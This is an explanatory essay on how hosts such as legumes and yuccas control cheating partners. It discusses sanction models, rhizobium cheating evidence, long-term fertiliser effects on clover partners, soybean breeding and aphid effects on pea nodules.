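Comparing yuccas with related plants would help. If yuccas drop damaged flowers no more readily than relatives that don't raise moths, the moths probably haven't changed the response. If yuccas are much more selective, or react more strongly to a moth's wound than to an equal wound from a needle, moths have probably shaped it. An old response to damage might also have become sharper after cheats appeared.

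### Cooperation through feedback alone

A host might not need to discriminate between partners at all. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* pairs one plant with one root fungus for ten rounds of growth. The plant is good at gathering carbon and the fungus at gathering phosphorus. Each needs equal amounts of both in the model, so its growth depends on whichever it has less of:

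plant growth = the smaller of (αX + εY) and (1 − γ)X

fungus growth = the smaller of (1 − ε)Y and (βY + γX)

Here X and Y are the sizes of the plant and the fungus. The plant gathers phosphorus with efficiency α and gives away a share γ of its carbon, while the fungus gathers carbon with efficiency β and gives away a share ε of its phosphorus.

Suppose both start at size 1, α and β are 0.1, and each gives away 40%. Both then grow by 0.5 in the first round and by 0.75 in the second. If the fungus keeps all its phosphorus instead, it still grows by only 0.5 in the first round, because it lacks the carbon to use the extra phosphorus. But the plant grows by only 0.1, so it has less carbon to share in the second round, and the fungus grows by 0.59 instead of 0.75. The fungus loses by cheating, even though the plant hasn't responded to the cheating.

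The researchers let the trading strategies evolve under 231 combinations of the efficiencies α and β, and stable mutualism appeared in 66% of them. It was always possible when both efficiencies were 75% or lower, and never when either was 95% or higher. Mutual need therefore favoured stability but didn't guarantee it, because some populations that began by taking from each other did more and more damage until one or both died out.

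The 66% is a share of the combinations tested and not an estimate of how many real partnerships are stable. The model also locks each plant to a single fungus. A real root can have many fungi, and a fungus that gives less then shares the resulting harm with its competitors. Sharp and Foster express this by making a symbiont's return from feedback proportional to

R × its own help + (1 − R) × the average help

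where R is the relatedness among the symbionts in a host. In the one-to-one model, R is effectively 1. At R = 0.1, only a tenth of the return depends on what the symbiont itself does, so feedback through the whole host is much weaker.

In the models so far, one side also has little influence over what the other does. *Negotiation, Sanctions, and Context Dependency in the Legume-Rhizobium Mutualism* (Akçay and Simms, 2011) instead treats trade between a plant and two nodules as a kind of chemical bargaining. The flows of carbon and nitrogen vary slightly at random. A change stays if it helps both sides and reverts if it harms both. If it helps one side and harms the other, trade with that nodule stops until either the plant or the nodule gives way.

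How long the plant can hold out depends on how well it grows with its other nodule. Suppose it grows at a rate of 10 now and would grow at 11 under the new terms. In the model, it holds out for a fraction p of the period, at which the loss from waiting equals the gain from winning:

p × (10 − growth with the other nodule alone) = (1 − p) × (11 − 10)

p is 1/3 if the plant can grow at 8 with the other nodule alone, and 1/6 if it can grow at only 5. The stoppage reduces the plant's growth at first but may get it better terms, so it is neither punishment for its own sake nor simple loss-cutting.

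In this model, the plant gave more to the cooperative strain only if that strain also provided a good fallback when the plant bargained with another nodule. Even then, less cooperative strains kept an advantage across the whole bacterial population. Feedback could preserve cooperation if the more cooperative strains tended to provide the better fallback. The bargaining itself is still a hypothesis, because little is known about how rhizobia might control the exchange.

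### Is enforcement everywhere?

Ågren and colleagues define enforcement much more broadly, as anything an organism or gene does that evolved at least partly because it curbs selfishness among cooperating partners. They argue that enforcement is often critical to cooperation at every level of life.

Some of their best examples come from inside organisms. The P element is a stretch of DNA that copies itself around the fruit fly genome and can harm the flies' offspring. Researchers first detected it in the 1970s, and American fly populations evolved a way of silencing it in less than 40 years. In the great eggfly butterfly, bacteria inherited from mothers can kill so many male eggs that only a few percent of adults are male, but a butterfly gene that blocks the killing can spread within a few generations. Elephants carry extra copies of a gene that makes damaged cells kill themselves, which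 may help explain why fewer elephants than humans die of cancer.

Ågren and colleagues accept that sharing a body or a host partly aligns the members' interests. They argue that conflict remains, and that the shared interest gives members something worth defending. The fruit fly and butterfly cases support this well, because a selfish element spread and a specific countermeasure followed. But a review of such cases can't show how many partnerships do without enforcement.

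Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, accepted that enforcement is central to cooperation but objected to defining it broadly. They wanted to reserve the word for manipulation by force that benefits the actor at the receiver's expense, and to separate harming uncooperative partners from rewarding cooperative ones. Ågren, Davies and Foster replied in print that their definition would include predators and parasites. They added that a host can favour good microbes either by feeding them or by poisoning the others, with the same effect on evolution.

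Helping good microbes and harming bad ones can have the same effect on how the microbes evolve. If a host starts with equal numbers of each, good microbes will make up two thirds of the next generation whether the host doubles their growth or halves that of the bad ones. The difference still matters to the host, because food and poison may take different amounts of resources to produce and the total number of microbes will differ.

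The definition used by Ågren and colleagues doesn't settle the argument over legumes and yuccas, because it depends on why a response evolved. They apply it strictly, noting that some worker policing may be a by-product of competition between workers and so not enforcement in the full sense. By the same standard, a plant's old response of dropping damaged flowers counts as enforcement only if cheating helped to shape its evolution.

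### When a host drops its partner

A host that only cuts its losses drops a partner when

value of the service < value of the resources elsewhere − cost of dropping the partner

This condition doesn't depend on how honest the partner has been. A mediocre partner is safe until the host has a better use for its resources, such as a better partner. Even a good partner becomes vulnerable when the host can get the same service using fewer resources, as happens to rhizobia in fertilised soil.

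A partner can also be safe because losing it would harm the host, as it would harm an acacia that no longer makes its own chemical defences.

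## Why do poor partners persist where hosts punish them?

Legumes still have useless partners, even though a host that cuts the growth of such partners every season should eventually get rid of them. Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent mutualism breakdown events in a legume rhizobia metapopulation*, tested 85 strains of rhizobia from ten wild populations of a small legume, *Acmispon strigosus*, along 700 kilometres of California. Six strains, from five populations, formed nodules but didn't help the plant grow. Another six formed almost no nodules.

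Six in 85 is only a rough estimate of how common useless strains are, because the researchers chose strains for variety rather than at random. They also collected nearly all of them from nodules or roots, and The Molecular Ecologist's *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (2020) points out that this could miss strains that no longer partner with plants and live well in the soil.

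### Cheats or defective partners?

Useless strains may be cheats or merely defective. In 2015, Jones and colleagues proposed a practical test that counts a strain as a cheat only if it helps its host less than the local average and does better than average on that host.

Few rhizobia seem to gain at their host's expense. Friesen (2012), in *Widespread fitness alignment in the legume–rhizobium symbiosis*, tallied 80 mutations in rhizobia. Nineteen harmed both partners, four helped both, and two helped the plant but harmed the bacteria. None helped the bacteria at the plant's expense. Among natural strains, those that produced more nodule mass tended to have larger host plants, with a pooled correlation of 0.83. Friesen concluded that most useless rhizobia are "defective" rather than "defectors".

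However, a correlation like this can arise even where strains benefit from cheating, if each plant has only one strain. In the invented ten-nodule plant, a strain did better by fixing nitrogen when it had the plant to itself, but better by idling when it shared the plant with another strain and the plant fed both equally. An experiment with one strain per plant would show only the first result.

Friesen's figures for strains in competition are less reassuring. Strains that won more nodules tended to be better for the plant, but the correlation was only 0.24 in the 14 experiments that set strains against each other or against the bacteria already in the soil. Most of the studies also paired plants with bacteria that hadn't evolved alongside them.

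*Interspecific conflict and the evolution of ineffective rhizobia* (Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested wild strains on *Acmispon* plants from the same sites. Of the 26 strains that formed nodules, one clearly passed the test. Plants with this strain grew to about 3 times the weight of uninfected plants, against an average of 7.5 times for all strains. Its nodules weighed 15.4 milligrams per plant, about twice the average, and its genetic type was common where it came from. A second strain did well on the plants but was not especially common in the wild.

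Across all 26 strains, the less helpful ones tended to be more common at their home sites. This link was weak (p = 0.045 for one set of genes and 0.035 for another), and the less helpful strains didn't have heavier nodules. They may have become common for reasons unrelated to how plants treated them. In the larger 2020 survey, the more helpful strains had bigger nodules.

A 2014 study by Porter and Simms, which Gano-Cohen and colleagues describe, gives better evidence for cheating. In experiments with another group of rhizobia and 18 host lines, the strains that helped plants less formed larger nodules. This happened even though each plant had only one strain, which should have favoured the helpful ones.

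Some strains of *Sinorhizobium meliloti* carry a gene, *hrrP*, that seems to help them cheat. It blocks nitrogen fixation while the bacteria form 5 to 10 times as many nodules and multiply inside them. But *Negotiating mutualism* (Wendlandt, Roberts et al., 2022) found that in strains from a natural population, the gene's effects ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the host's genes and the year of the experiment.

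Some studies have looked for cheats where several strains share a plant and found few. *Phenotypic and genomic signatures of interspecies cooperation and conflict* reports that plants and rhizobia still tended to do well together when strains shared a plant. The pattern may extend beyond legumes. *Community interactions among microbes give rise to host-microbiome mutualisms in an aquatic plant* studied duckweed and found no bacterial strain that raised its own fitness above average while lowering the plant's below average.

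A preprint from November 2026, *Differences in nodulation among rhizobia strains can obscure plant benefits per nodule*, identifies three more strains that may be poor partners. The researchers gave soybeans 20 field strains, one per plant, and tracked nodule growth from photographs. They also measured the hydrogen that nitrogenase releases, to estimate how much nitrogen the nodules were fixing. Most differences in seed yield came from differences in the total mass of nodules on a plant. But the three strains with the greatest nodule mass gave the least yield benefit.

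If nodule mass reflects the number of bacterial descendants, these three strains look like cheats. But legumes limit the number of nodules they form once they have enough nitrogen, so a plant with only a poor strain may keep adding nodules because it is still short of nitrogen. In a field, good strains in the plant's other nodules would end the shortage, and the poor strain would lose its advantage. The researchers call plants with one strain an imperfect proxy for plants in the field.

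The soybean work also casts doubt on how biologists measure benefit. For 2 of the 12 strains in a second experiment, the plant's size at six weeks was a poor guide to the final weight of its seeds. Most of the other studies here measured growth rather than seed weight.

### Can hosts improve their bacteria?

Experiments that pass rhizobia through one set of plants after another suggest that sanctions by at least some hosts are strong enough to change a bacterial population. For those hosts, weak sanctions are therefore unlikely to explain why poor strains persist.

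The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020) describes an experiment with five genetic lines of a legume. On some of the lines, the more beneficial strain took over completely within three generations. Four of the five lines ended up with bacteria that gave more to the plant and got more from it, partly because of new mutations.

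Quides, Weisberg and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental evolution can enhance benefits of rhizobia to novel legume hosts*, started with less promising partners, two strains of bacteria that barely helped the small legume *Lotus japonicus*. They used two types of the plant, the ordinary MG-20 and a mutant, *har1*, that can form six times as many nodules. They let the bacteria live in nodules for four weeks, crushed the nodules, grew the bacteria in a flask and put them on new plants. Most lines went through 15 rounds. The plants came from the same stock each time, so only the bacteria could evolve.

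| Strain and host | Rounds | Plant growth with evolved bacteria, compared with their ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| CE3 on *har1* | 15 | Greater at four weeks in both replicates, but no different at six |
| CE3 on MG-20 | 15 | No different at four weeks, and greater at six in one of two replicates |
| NGR234 on *har1* | 10 | No different |
| NGR234 on MG-20 | 15 | No different |

Only one of the four combinations clearly improved. In that combination, the plants' leaves contained no more nitrogen than before, so Quides and colleagues think the bacteria had become less of a burden but were not fixing more nitrogen. The gain had disappeared by six weeks, and in one replicate the nodules were breaking down faster than those containing the ancestral bacteria. The experiment had rewarded the bacteria only for what they did in the first four weeks.

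Timing may also explain why NGR234 didn't improve. On MG-20, this strain takes 8 to 12 weeks to reach its full rate of nitrogen fixation, so a plant harvested at four weeks had received little nitrogen to reward it for. On *har1*, the strain also lost five rounds to contamination. The genetic evidence for CE3 is fairly weak because the researchers couldn't show that any of the mutations they found had spread throughout a population.

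The bacteria in this experiment evolved under simpler conditions than they would in the wild. No strains arrived from outside, the plants were always the same type, and between plants the bacteria lived in a flask instead of in soil.

### New defects and borrowed genes

Mutation supplies new useless strains even if every host punishes them. When supply and removal balance, their share of the population is roughly

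share of useless strains = rate at which good strains turn useless ÷ reproductive disadvantage of being useless

Suppose one in 1,000 fixing bacteria gives rise to a non-fixing line each season. If non-fixing bacteria leave half as many descendants as fixing ones, they settle at 0.2% of the population. But if the energy they save by not fixing cuts their disadvantage to less than 6%, as in the earlier example of a punished cheat, they settle at about 1.8%, nine times as high.

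Gano-Cohen and colleagues found signs of this process when they drew a family tree of their 85 strains in 2020. Nitrogen fixation had disappeared at least three or four separate times. The useless strains appeared only at the tips of the tree, as expected if such strains arise often but don't last long enough to found large lineages.

Bacteria can also become poor partners by acquiring genes. In these rhizobia, many of the genes for forming nodules and fixing nitrogen sit in a block called a symbiosis island, which can move from one bacterium to another. Up to three of the six useless strains may descend from bacteria that recently picked up an island and couldn't form nodules before that. Chomicki and colleagues wouldn't count those strains as cheats, because their ancestors never helped a plant.

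*Pangenome Evolution Reconciles Robustness and Instability of Rhizobial Symbiosis* compared hundreds of genomes and found that moving and reshuffling symbiosis genes produces uncooperative strains, but also gives other strains the ability to serve legumes and spreads the partnership to new host species. The symbiosis as a whole therefore persists even though any one partnership is unstable.

### Strains that do well elsewhere

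A bacterial strain that is a poor partner for one legume may be a good partner for another, and keep spreading from the second to the first. *Polyhydroxyalkanoate synthesis by Sinorhizobium meliloti drives a host-specific collapse in symbiosis with Medicago sativa* traces one such case to clusters of genes for making a carbon storage compound. Strains with active clusters are poor partners for alfalfa but not for every host.

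Small genetic differences between plants of the same species can also affect which bacterial strains do best. *Mutations in legume genes that influence symbiosis create a complex selective landscape* describes an experiment that put a mixture of 86 strains on 18 mutant lines of one legume, each with a disrupted symbiosis gene. Few of the mutations changed how many bacteria the nodules held, but many changed which strains did best. Disabling a gene is more drastic than most natural variation, so wild plants may differ less in the strains they favour.

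The useless strains on *Acmispon* don't seem to persist by being useful to a different host. In 2019, Gano-Cohen and colleagues tested every strain on two lines of *Acmispon strigosus* and on a related species, and the strains that helped one host little also helped the others little. They found a possible refuge in some lines of *Acmispon strigosus*, which make nodules of similar size whatever the strain, while other lines grow bigger nodules for better strains. The two least helpful strains both came from a site where the tested plants didn't adjust nodule size. This is weak evidence because it comes from one site, and all the plant lines researchers have tested do hold back useless bacteria inside the nodules.

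Rhizobia also live in soil between hosts, and traits that help them there need not help a plant. *Evolving together, evolving apart*, a review, notes that biologists still know little about how this shift in selection between soil and host affects microbial evolution.

A strain can also gain an advantage by being good at reaching the root, which has little to do with how much it helps the plant. UC Riverside News' *Root nodules* (2023) reports on an experiment that gave plants two strains at a time instead of one. Competition favoured a fast-growing strain that did little for the plant. Joel Sachs, who led the research, said that adding a second strain "fundamentally shifts the balance of benefits that the hosts receive".

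### Paying before evaluating

A legume can't tell whether a strain is useful until it has built a nodule for it, so even a useless strain receives some carbon. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* models the consequences by dividing the carbon a plant supplies into two kinds. Construction carbon builds the site where plant and symbiont trade, and all symbionts can use it. Allocated carbon comes later, and the plant withholds a share f of it from the symbionts that give nothing back.

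In the model, a symbiont's birth rate rises with the carbon it gets, up to a maximum b, and it dies at a constant rate d. Serving the plant cuts the birth rate by a share s. Each type therefore needs a minimum supply of carbon to keep its numbers steady, and the type that can survive on less drives out the other. The helpful type needs less allocated carbon than the useless one if

f > s × b / (b − d)

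Suppose b is 1, d is 0.5 and s is 0.2. The plant must then withhold more than 40% of the allocated carbon from useless symbionts. If it withholds 80%, and the birth rate reaches half its maximum at 1 unit of carbon, the minimum supplies are:

| | If all the carbon is construction carbon | If all the carbon is allocated carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful symbiont | 1.67 units | 1.67 units |
| Useless symbiont | 1 unit | 5 units |

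The useless symbiont outcompetes the helpful one for construction carbon because it uses none of it to help the plant, but the helpful one is the better competitor for allocated carbon. Both types survive when the plant supplies a suitable mixture of the two kinds of carbon.

A useless strain might even specialise in living off the construction carbon that plants supply at the start, by spreading or settling quickly. Harsher treatment later couldn't prevent this cheating. The plant could only supply less carbon at the start, which would also leave good partners with less to get started on.

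### Getting in on a signal

Bacteria can send the signals that get them into a root without being able to fix nitrogen. Chen and colleagues point out that non-fixing bacteria can acquire this signalling ability by receiving a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, from compatible rhizobia.

A non-fixing strain can leave more offspring than a fixing strain, despite sanctions, if more plants accept its signal. Suppose a fixing strain's signal gets it into 40 of every 100 available nodules and it leaves 10 offspring in each, for a total of 400. A non-fixing strain with a more widely accepted signal gets into 90 of every 100. Sanctions limit it to 5 offspring in each, but it still leaves 450.

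Yoder and Tiffin, in *Sanctions, partner recognition, and variation in mutualism* (2017), modelled the evolution of hosts and symbionts. One host gene controls sanctions and another controls which signals the host recognises, while one symbiont gene controls cooperation and another controls the signal. Sanctions and cooperation affected the evolution of recognition and signalling, and vice versa, and differences among partners persisted without destroying the mutualism. Simulations of populations divided into separate groups gave similar results.

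In the model, variation among partners can last when hosts respond to partners' signals as well as to the service they provide. To show that this happens in real soils, researchers would have to measure how much of a strain's success comes from entering roots and how much comes from the host's treatment of it afterwards.

### Competition that keeps both kinds

Sanctions may sometimes help create a lasting split between good partners and cheats. Ferriere, Bronstein and colleagues (2002), in *Cheating and the evolutionary stability of mutualisms*, modelled two species that can't live without each other. Members of each species compete for what the other provides. Each individual inherits how much service it provides, and providing that service lowers its own fitness.

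If generous and stingy individuals compete equally well, service falls until both species die out. The outcome can change if the more generous ones have an advantage in the competition, for example because partners prefer them. For an individual of the first species, the effect of giving slightly more is

net gain = a × v × x × y − added cost of service

where a is the strength of the competitive advantage, v is the service that each member of the other species gives, and x and y are the sizes of the two populations. If the other species gives less, v falls and generosity pays less here too, so a decline in one species can drag down the other.

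Three of the cases that Ferriere and colleagues tried show how much depends on a:

| Value of a in the two species | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | Service falls until both species die out |
| 0.035 and 0.035 | Service settles at a level both can sustain |
| 0.30 and 0.20 | Individuals compete to give ever more, until the cost drives both species extinct |

In the middle case, a species can split into a generous type and a cheating type if each extra unit of service burdens the provider less than the one before. The generous type wins more of the partner's goods, while the cheating type bears a smaller burden, and neither can displace the other. Under some conditions, the partner species receives more in total after the split than before.

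The age of the cheating lineages could help show which explanation applies. Cheats maintained by competition should form old lineages, while defective strains produced by mutation should be young and scattered. The useless strains on *Acmispon* fit the mutation explanation. The yucca moths that no longer pollinate fit the competition explanation better, since they have lived alongside pollinating species for over a million years.

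## What makes a host lose control?

Yucca moths and Cape honeybees get past their hosts' controls because of changes in the insects. A host can also lose control because of changes in itself or its surroundings. A plant that takes up nitrogen from fertiliser may no longer need its bacteria. A crop may lose the ability to tell good bacteria from bad after generations of breeding in fields where that ability made little difference to its yield. A plant under attack by insects may have fewer resources for managing its roots.

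Biologists have studied the effects of fertiliser the longest. They know fairly well what it did to the bacteria at one site in Michigan, but not whether it acted by weakening the plants' sanctions.

### Thirty-three years of fertiliser

Ecologists at the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan have maintained six pairs of small, untilled plots since 1989. In each pair, they add nitrogen to one plot in amounts typical of farming and leave the other unfertilised.

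*Long‐term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less‐cooperative mutualists* (Weese, Heath and colleagues, 2015) compared rhizobia from plots fertilised with nitrogen for 22 years with rhizobia from unfertilised plots. Clover plants given strains from the fertilised plots produced 17–30% less biomass and had less chlorophyll in their leaves than plants given strains from the unfertilised plots.

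Gordon, Klinger and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia*, searched for the genetic change behind this in the same 63 strains, 28 of them from fertilised plots. The strains from fertilised plots weren't a separate lineage. Of the genes they examined, variation in *nifD*, which codes for part of nitrogenase, best matched how much the strains helped clover. That suggests the bacteria had become worse at fixing nitrogen, not just at signalling to roots. The evidence is thin, though, because only 16 of the 456 positions compared in *nifD* helped show how the strains were related.

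Worse strains explained only part of the damage, since clover did much worse with whole soil from the fertilised plots than tests of single strains would predict. Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown between legumes and rhizobia*, returned to the plots after 33 years of fertiliser to look for what those tests had missed.

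The researchers took 48 soil cores, four from each plot. They mixed soil from each core with liquid and poured a little into pots that each held one white or alsike clover seedling. The plants received no nitrogen during the experiment. After eight weeks, plants given microbes from fertilised soil had 55% less biomass above ground.

The researchers then sequenced bacterial DNA from the field soil, the pots, the root surfaces and the nodules. They found two changes:

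- Clover's main partner was scarcer. A DNA sequence matching *Rhizobium leguminosarum*, the species that dominates clover nodules there, was about three times rarer in fertilised field soil. The genus *Rhizobium* as a whole had not declined, because some of its other members had become more common.
- The partners in the nodules were worse. These bacteria carry their symbiosis genes on a plasmid, and earlier work had identified good and poor versions of it. One poor version was more than 28 times as abundant in the nodules of plants that had received fertilised soil.

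Seedlings were less likely to form any nodules in soil where the main partner was rare. Plants were smaller when the poor plasmid dominated their nodules, whichever kind of plot the soil came from.

Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to rarer partners and half to worse ones. But their statistical model estimated an effect of 0.44 standard deviations for the main partner's abundance and 0.25 for the poor plasmid, which is closer to two thirds and one third. The two estimates didn't differ significantly (P = 0.33), but that doesn't show they are equal, and the plasmid's effect narrowly missed significance in this model (P = 0.069). The effect of abundance has a clearer explanation, since three quarters of it came from whether the seedlings formed nodules.

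The DNA also can't show which bacteria carried the poor plasmid, because Bedwell and colleagues sequenced the plasmid gene separately from the gene that identifies the species. Some of the poor plasmids could have been in other species.

### Did the clover stop punishing?

Fertiliser could produce these results without changing how clover treats its nodules. Bedwell and colleagues list weaker sanctions as one possible cause, along with competition from other soil bacteria and from plants that use free nitrogen better and crowd out clover. Added nitrogen also leaves less light and fewer legumes, so GEMS's *untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* describes an experiment to separate some of these causes.

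The crowding out of clover could matter even if every remaining plant punished bad nodules as harshly as before. Suppose a good strain leaves 1 descendant per bacterium each season in the soil and a poor strain leaves 1.1. Nodules add further descendants, but sanctions halve the number for the poor strain. If fertiliser reduces the clover to a tenth of its former abundance, nodules add only a tenth as many:

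| | Good strain | Poor strain |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of clover | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6 |
| A tenth as much clover | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1.1 + 0.05 = 1.15 |

The poor strain now spreads, even though sanctions still halve its reproduction in nodules. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the poor strains in Michigan have such an advantage in the soil.

To test whether nitrogen weakens the sanctions themselves, researchers have to give plants both good and bad strains at different nitrogen levels. A plant in nitrogen-rich soil usually feeds all its nodules less, but selection among the bacteria depends on whether the plant still feeds nodules with good strains more than the others.

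Oono and colleagues tested this on common beans with two strains of nitrogen-fixing bacteria. The ordinary strain is a mediocre partner because it stores some of its carbon as PHB, a compound that helps bacteria survive and reproduce. A mutant that can't make PHB fixes more nitrogen for the carbon it burns. The researchers divided each plant's roots, put one strain on each half and added nitrate at one of three levels.

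| On plants with both strains | No nitrate | High nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Average nodule weight, efficient strain | 4.3 mg | 1.9 mg |
| Average nodule weight, mediocre strain | 3.1 mg | 1.6 mg |
| PHB per cell, mediocre strain | 0.17 pg | 0.08 pg |

Without nitrate, the mediocre strain's nodules were 28% lighter than the efficient strain's. With high nitrate they were only 16% lighter, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By this measure, fertiliser weakened the sanction, but the difference without nitrate wasn't quite significant either (P = 0.08), so the experiment gives little information about how far the sanction weakened.

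The mediocre strain also stored less than half as much PHB per cell at high nitrate, so it lost much of what it gained by holding back. Oono and colleagues conclude that nitrate may not undermine sanctions overall. To settle this, they would need to know how many descendants a bacterium gains from a bigger nodule and how many from more stored PHB.

Other short experiments suggest that plants still sanction bad nodules when given fertiliser. When Kiers, Rousseau and Denison gave soybeans nitrate in 2006, good and bad nodules shrank in proportion, so the good ones kept their relative advantage. But, as in the argon experiments, the bad nodules held normal bacteria, which couldn't save energy as a cheat would. Several later studies also found strong sanctions in fertilised plants, but Oono and colleagues point out that these studies mostly compared useful strains with one that gave no benefit.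 In rich soil, a plant might still punish a useless strain but no longer tell a mediocre one from a good one.

West and colleagues' models predict that soil nitrogen should hardly affect the evolution of nitrogen fixation, but they assume that plants in fertile soil keep punishing even slightly worse strains.

### Fertilised fields where the bacteria did not get worse

The decline in Michigan isn't a general result. In 2017, Schmidt, Weese and Lau reported on soybean rhizobia from another experiment at the same station, which had compared conventional, no-till, low-input and organic farming for 24 years. According to the LTER Network, the research programme that includes the station, they found no significant differences between the farming systems in how much the bacteria benefited soybeans. This is only weak evidence that fertiliser is harmless, because the tests of individual strains used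 just three plants per strain and the farming systems differed in much more than nitrogen.

A one-season experiment in Ontario found a change in the opposite direction. In *Short-term fertilizer application alters phenotypic traits of symbiotic nitrogen fixing bacteria* (2015), Simonsen, Han and colleagues spread a complete fertiliser, with phosphorus, potassium and trace nutrients as well as nitrogen, on 8 of 16 small plots where black medick grew. They then isolated 191 strains of the bacteria and tested each on five plants. Plants with strains from the fertilised plots produced more flowers and fruit than plants with strains from the unfertilised plots (P = 0.039).

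One possible reason is that the phosphorus can encourage legumes to form nodules, which might increase the rewards for good partners. The strains from fertilised plots also responded more strongly to fertiliser in laboratory cultures without a plant. Selection may therefore have acted on how the bacteria lived in the soil, and their quality as partners may have changed as a side effect.

Yet when Simonsen and colleagues gave plants whole soil instead of single strains, those with fertilised soil grew less. They had balanced the soils' chemistry by adding sterilised soil from the opposite treatment to each pot, so living organisms, possibly root fungi, probably caused the difference. Testing only whole soil would have suggested that the rhizobia had become worse, although the strains tested singly had become better.

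Bedwell and colleagues avoided part of this problem by sequencing the bacteria. They have good evidence that clover's partners became rarer and worse under fertiliser, but weaker sanctions are only a possible explanation.

### Soybeans bred where bad bacteria did little harm

Farm fields often contain nitrogen left over from other crops, and farmers may coat soybean seeds with good bacteria before planting. Under these conditions, a soybean that can't discriminate between bacterial strains may yield as well as one that can, so breeders who select for yield could breed out that ability without noticing. Similarly, in Foster and Kokko's model of decaying controls, hosts stop choosing once choosing no longer benefits them.

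In 2007, Kiers, Hutton and Denison looked for such a loss in six soybean varieties from 60 years of breeding. They grew the plants in unfertilised fields with mixtures of nitrogen-fixing bacteria and close relatives that fixed none. Ledford (2007), in *Bacteria get the upper hand on modern crops*, reports that the non-fixing bacteria reduced seed production more in the newer varieties. Denison said the difference was large enough to cancel the yield gained over all 60 years.

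*Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions*, a review, explains that the researchers also measured how close each variety came to its full potential with bacteria when given a mixture of them. The older varieties came closer, which suggests that the newer ones weren't simply poor plants for unfertilised soil.

Seed yield shows how well a plant coped with the mixture, but not how. An older variety might starve bad nodules more severely, or it might lose less from having some. Six varieties are also too few to establish why the trait changed. Denison suggested that fertile soil and added bacteria had hidden the decline from breeders, but also that breeders in some regions may have valued traits such as disease resistance more. So the experiment shows that newer varieties do worse in mixtures, but the claim that they discriminate less against bad bacteria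 is an inference, as is any explanation of why.

Evidence from other crops is sparse and inconsistent. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes*, found very few experiments on the question. In some, including work on peas and alfalfa, wild plants and old varieties did better. But a comparison of 31 cultivated and 17 wild soybeans suggested that domestication had increased the capacity to fix nitrogen.

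Cultivated soybeans have also kept at least one way of excluding poor partners. A version of the gene *Rj4* stops many strains of *Bradyrhizobium elkanii* from forming nodules. This species fixes little nitrogen for soybeans and makes a compound that yellows their leaves. Liu and colleagues cite a survey that found the protective version in 63% of wild soybeans and 66% of cultivated ones from Southeast Asia, where the warm climate suits *B. elkanii*. In cultivated soybeans from East Asia, the figure was 27%. We would expect this pattern if plants keep a defence where they still need it. However, *Rj4* recognises particular bacteria and doesn't respond to how much nitrogen they supply.

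### Peas under attack by aphids

A plant can also lose some of its control within weeks. *Managing Friends and Foes* describes an experiment on one wild and one domesticated type of pea. The researchers added a nitrogen-fixing strain of bacteria and a non-fixing mutant, each made to glow in a different colour. Four weeks later, they enclosed a few aphids on the top shoot of some plants for 72 hours. Two weeks later, they photographed the roots and measured how much of each nodule each strain occupied.

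In nodules that held both strains, the fixing strain occupied 39% more area than the mutant on plants without aphids, but about the same area on plants that had been exposed to aphids. The result was the same whether or not the aphids carried a plant virus, so their feeding was enough. The researchers assigned aphids to plants at random, so we can be fairly confident that the aphids caused the change.

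The plants kept most of their control, however. Only about 15% of the nodules held both strains. Among nodules with one strain, those with the fixing strain were about twice as large as those with the mutant, and they were still significantly larger on plants with aphids. The researchers caution that two weeks may have been too short to show a change in the growth of whole nodules.

The 39% difference conflicts with Underwood and colleagues' finding that peas treat a mixed nodule as a unit. The aphid study measured over a thousand mixed nodules, so it may have detected an effect that smaller studies missed. But it also used a different kind of mutant, which can't take up the acids that bacteroids normally live on. Such a strain might occupy less of a nodule even if the plant treated both strains alike, in which case the aphids may have changed something other than a sanction.

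The image software could also mistake two touching nodules for one mixed nodule, which would make punishment between nodules look like punishment within one. But this mistake can't easily explain why the difference disappeared, because punishment between nodules continued on plants with aphids.

The researchers interpret the result as a trade-off between defence and sanctions. Both can involve killing the plant's own cells, and some hormones that plants use against insects also affect their partnership with rhizobia. In support, the researchers report that plants with stricter sanctions inside mixed nodules had more virus in their leaves. This correlation comes from 20 plants and is barely significant (P = 0.046). It also doesn't show whether strict sanctions weakened the plants' defences or the virus somehow affected the nodules. The experiment shows that aphids changed what happened in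 mixed nodules, but the researchers are inferring that defence and sanctions compete for resources or signals.

### Three incomplete cases

For a loss of control to ruin a partnership, the control has to weaken, poor partners have to spread as a result, and the host has to suffer for it. None of the three cases has clear evidence for all of these steps:

| | Does the control weaken? | Do poor partners spread? | Does the host do worse? |
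|---|---|---|---|
| The host needs the service less (fertiliser) | Uncertain, with mixed results in beans and soybeans | Yes in Michigan clover, but not detected in soybeans | Yes, clover grew 55% less with the microbes from fertilised soil |
| The host's ancestors had little use for discrimination (breeding) | Inferred from seed yields | Plausible, but seed yields can't show it | Yes, newer soybeans lost more yield in mixtures |
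| The host is defending itself (aphids) | Yes in mixed nodules, but not detected between nodules | The experiment was too short to tell | Not detected in shoot weight after two weeks |

In the Michigan fertiliser case, researchers can see that the bacteria got worse, but not how the plants treated them over the 33 years. In the aphid experiment, by contrast, researchers saw within two weeks that the plants had changed how they treated the bacteria, but they don't know whether aphids are common enough in fields for this to affect which strains survive.

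### Can a host regain control?

The rhizobia might not become cooperative again after the fertiliser stops. Jennifer Lau, who worked on the Michigan studies, told the LTER Network that only further experiments will show whether they do. In the invented clover field, the good strain recovers once nodules add more than 0.2 descendants per bacterium, a fifth of the original number, so the clover would have to return first.

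Adding bacteria to the soil might help the clover return. Bedwell and colleagues suggest that even low-quality partners could improve growth, since many plants suffered because they formed no nodules. But if other soil bacteria have displaced the clover's main partner, they may displace it again.

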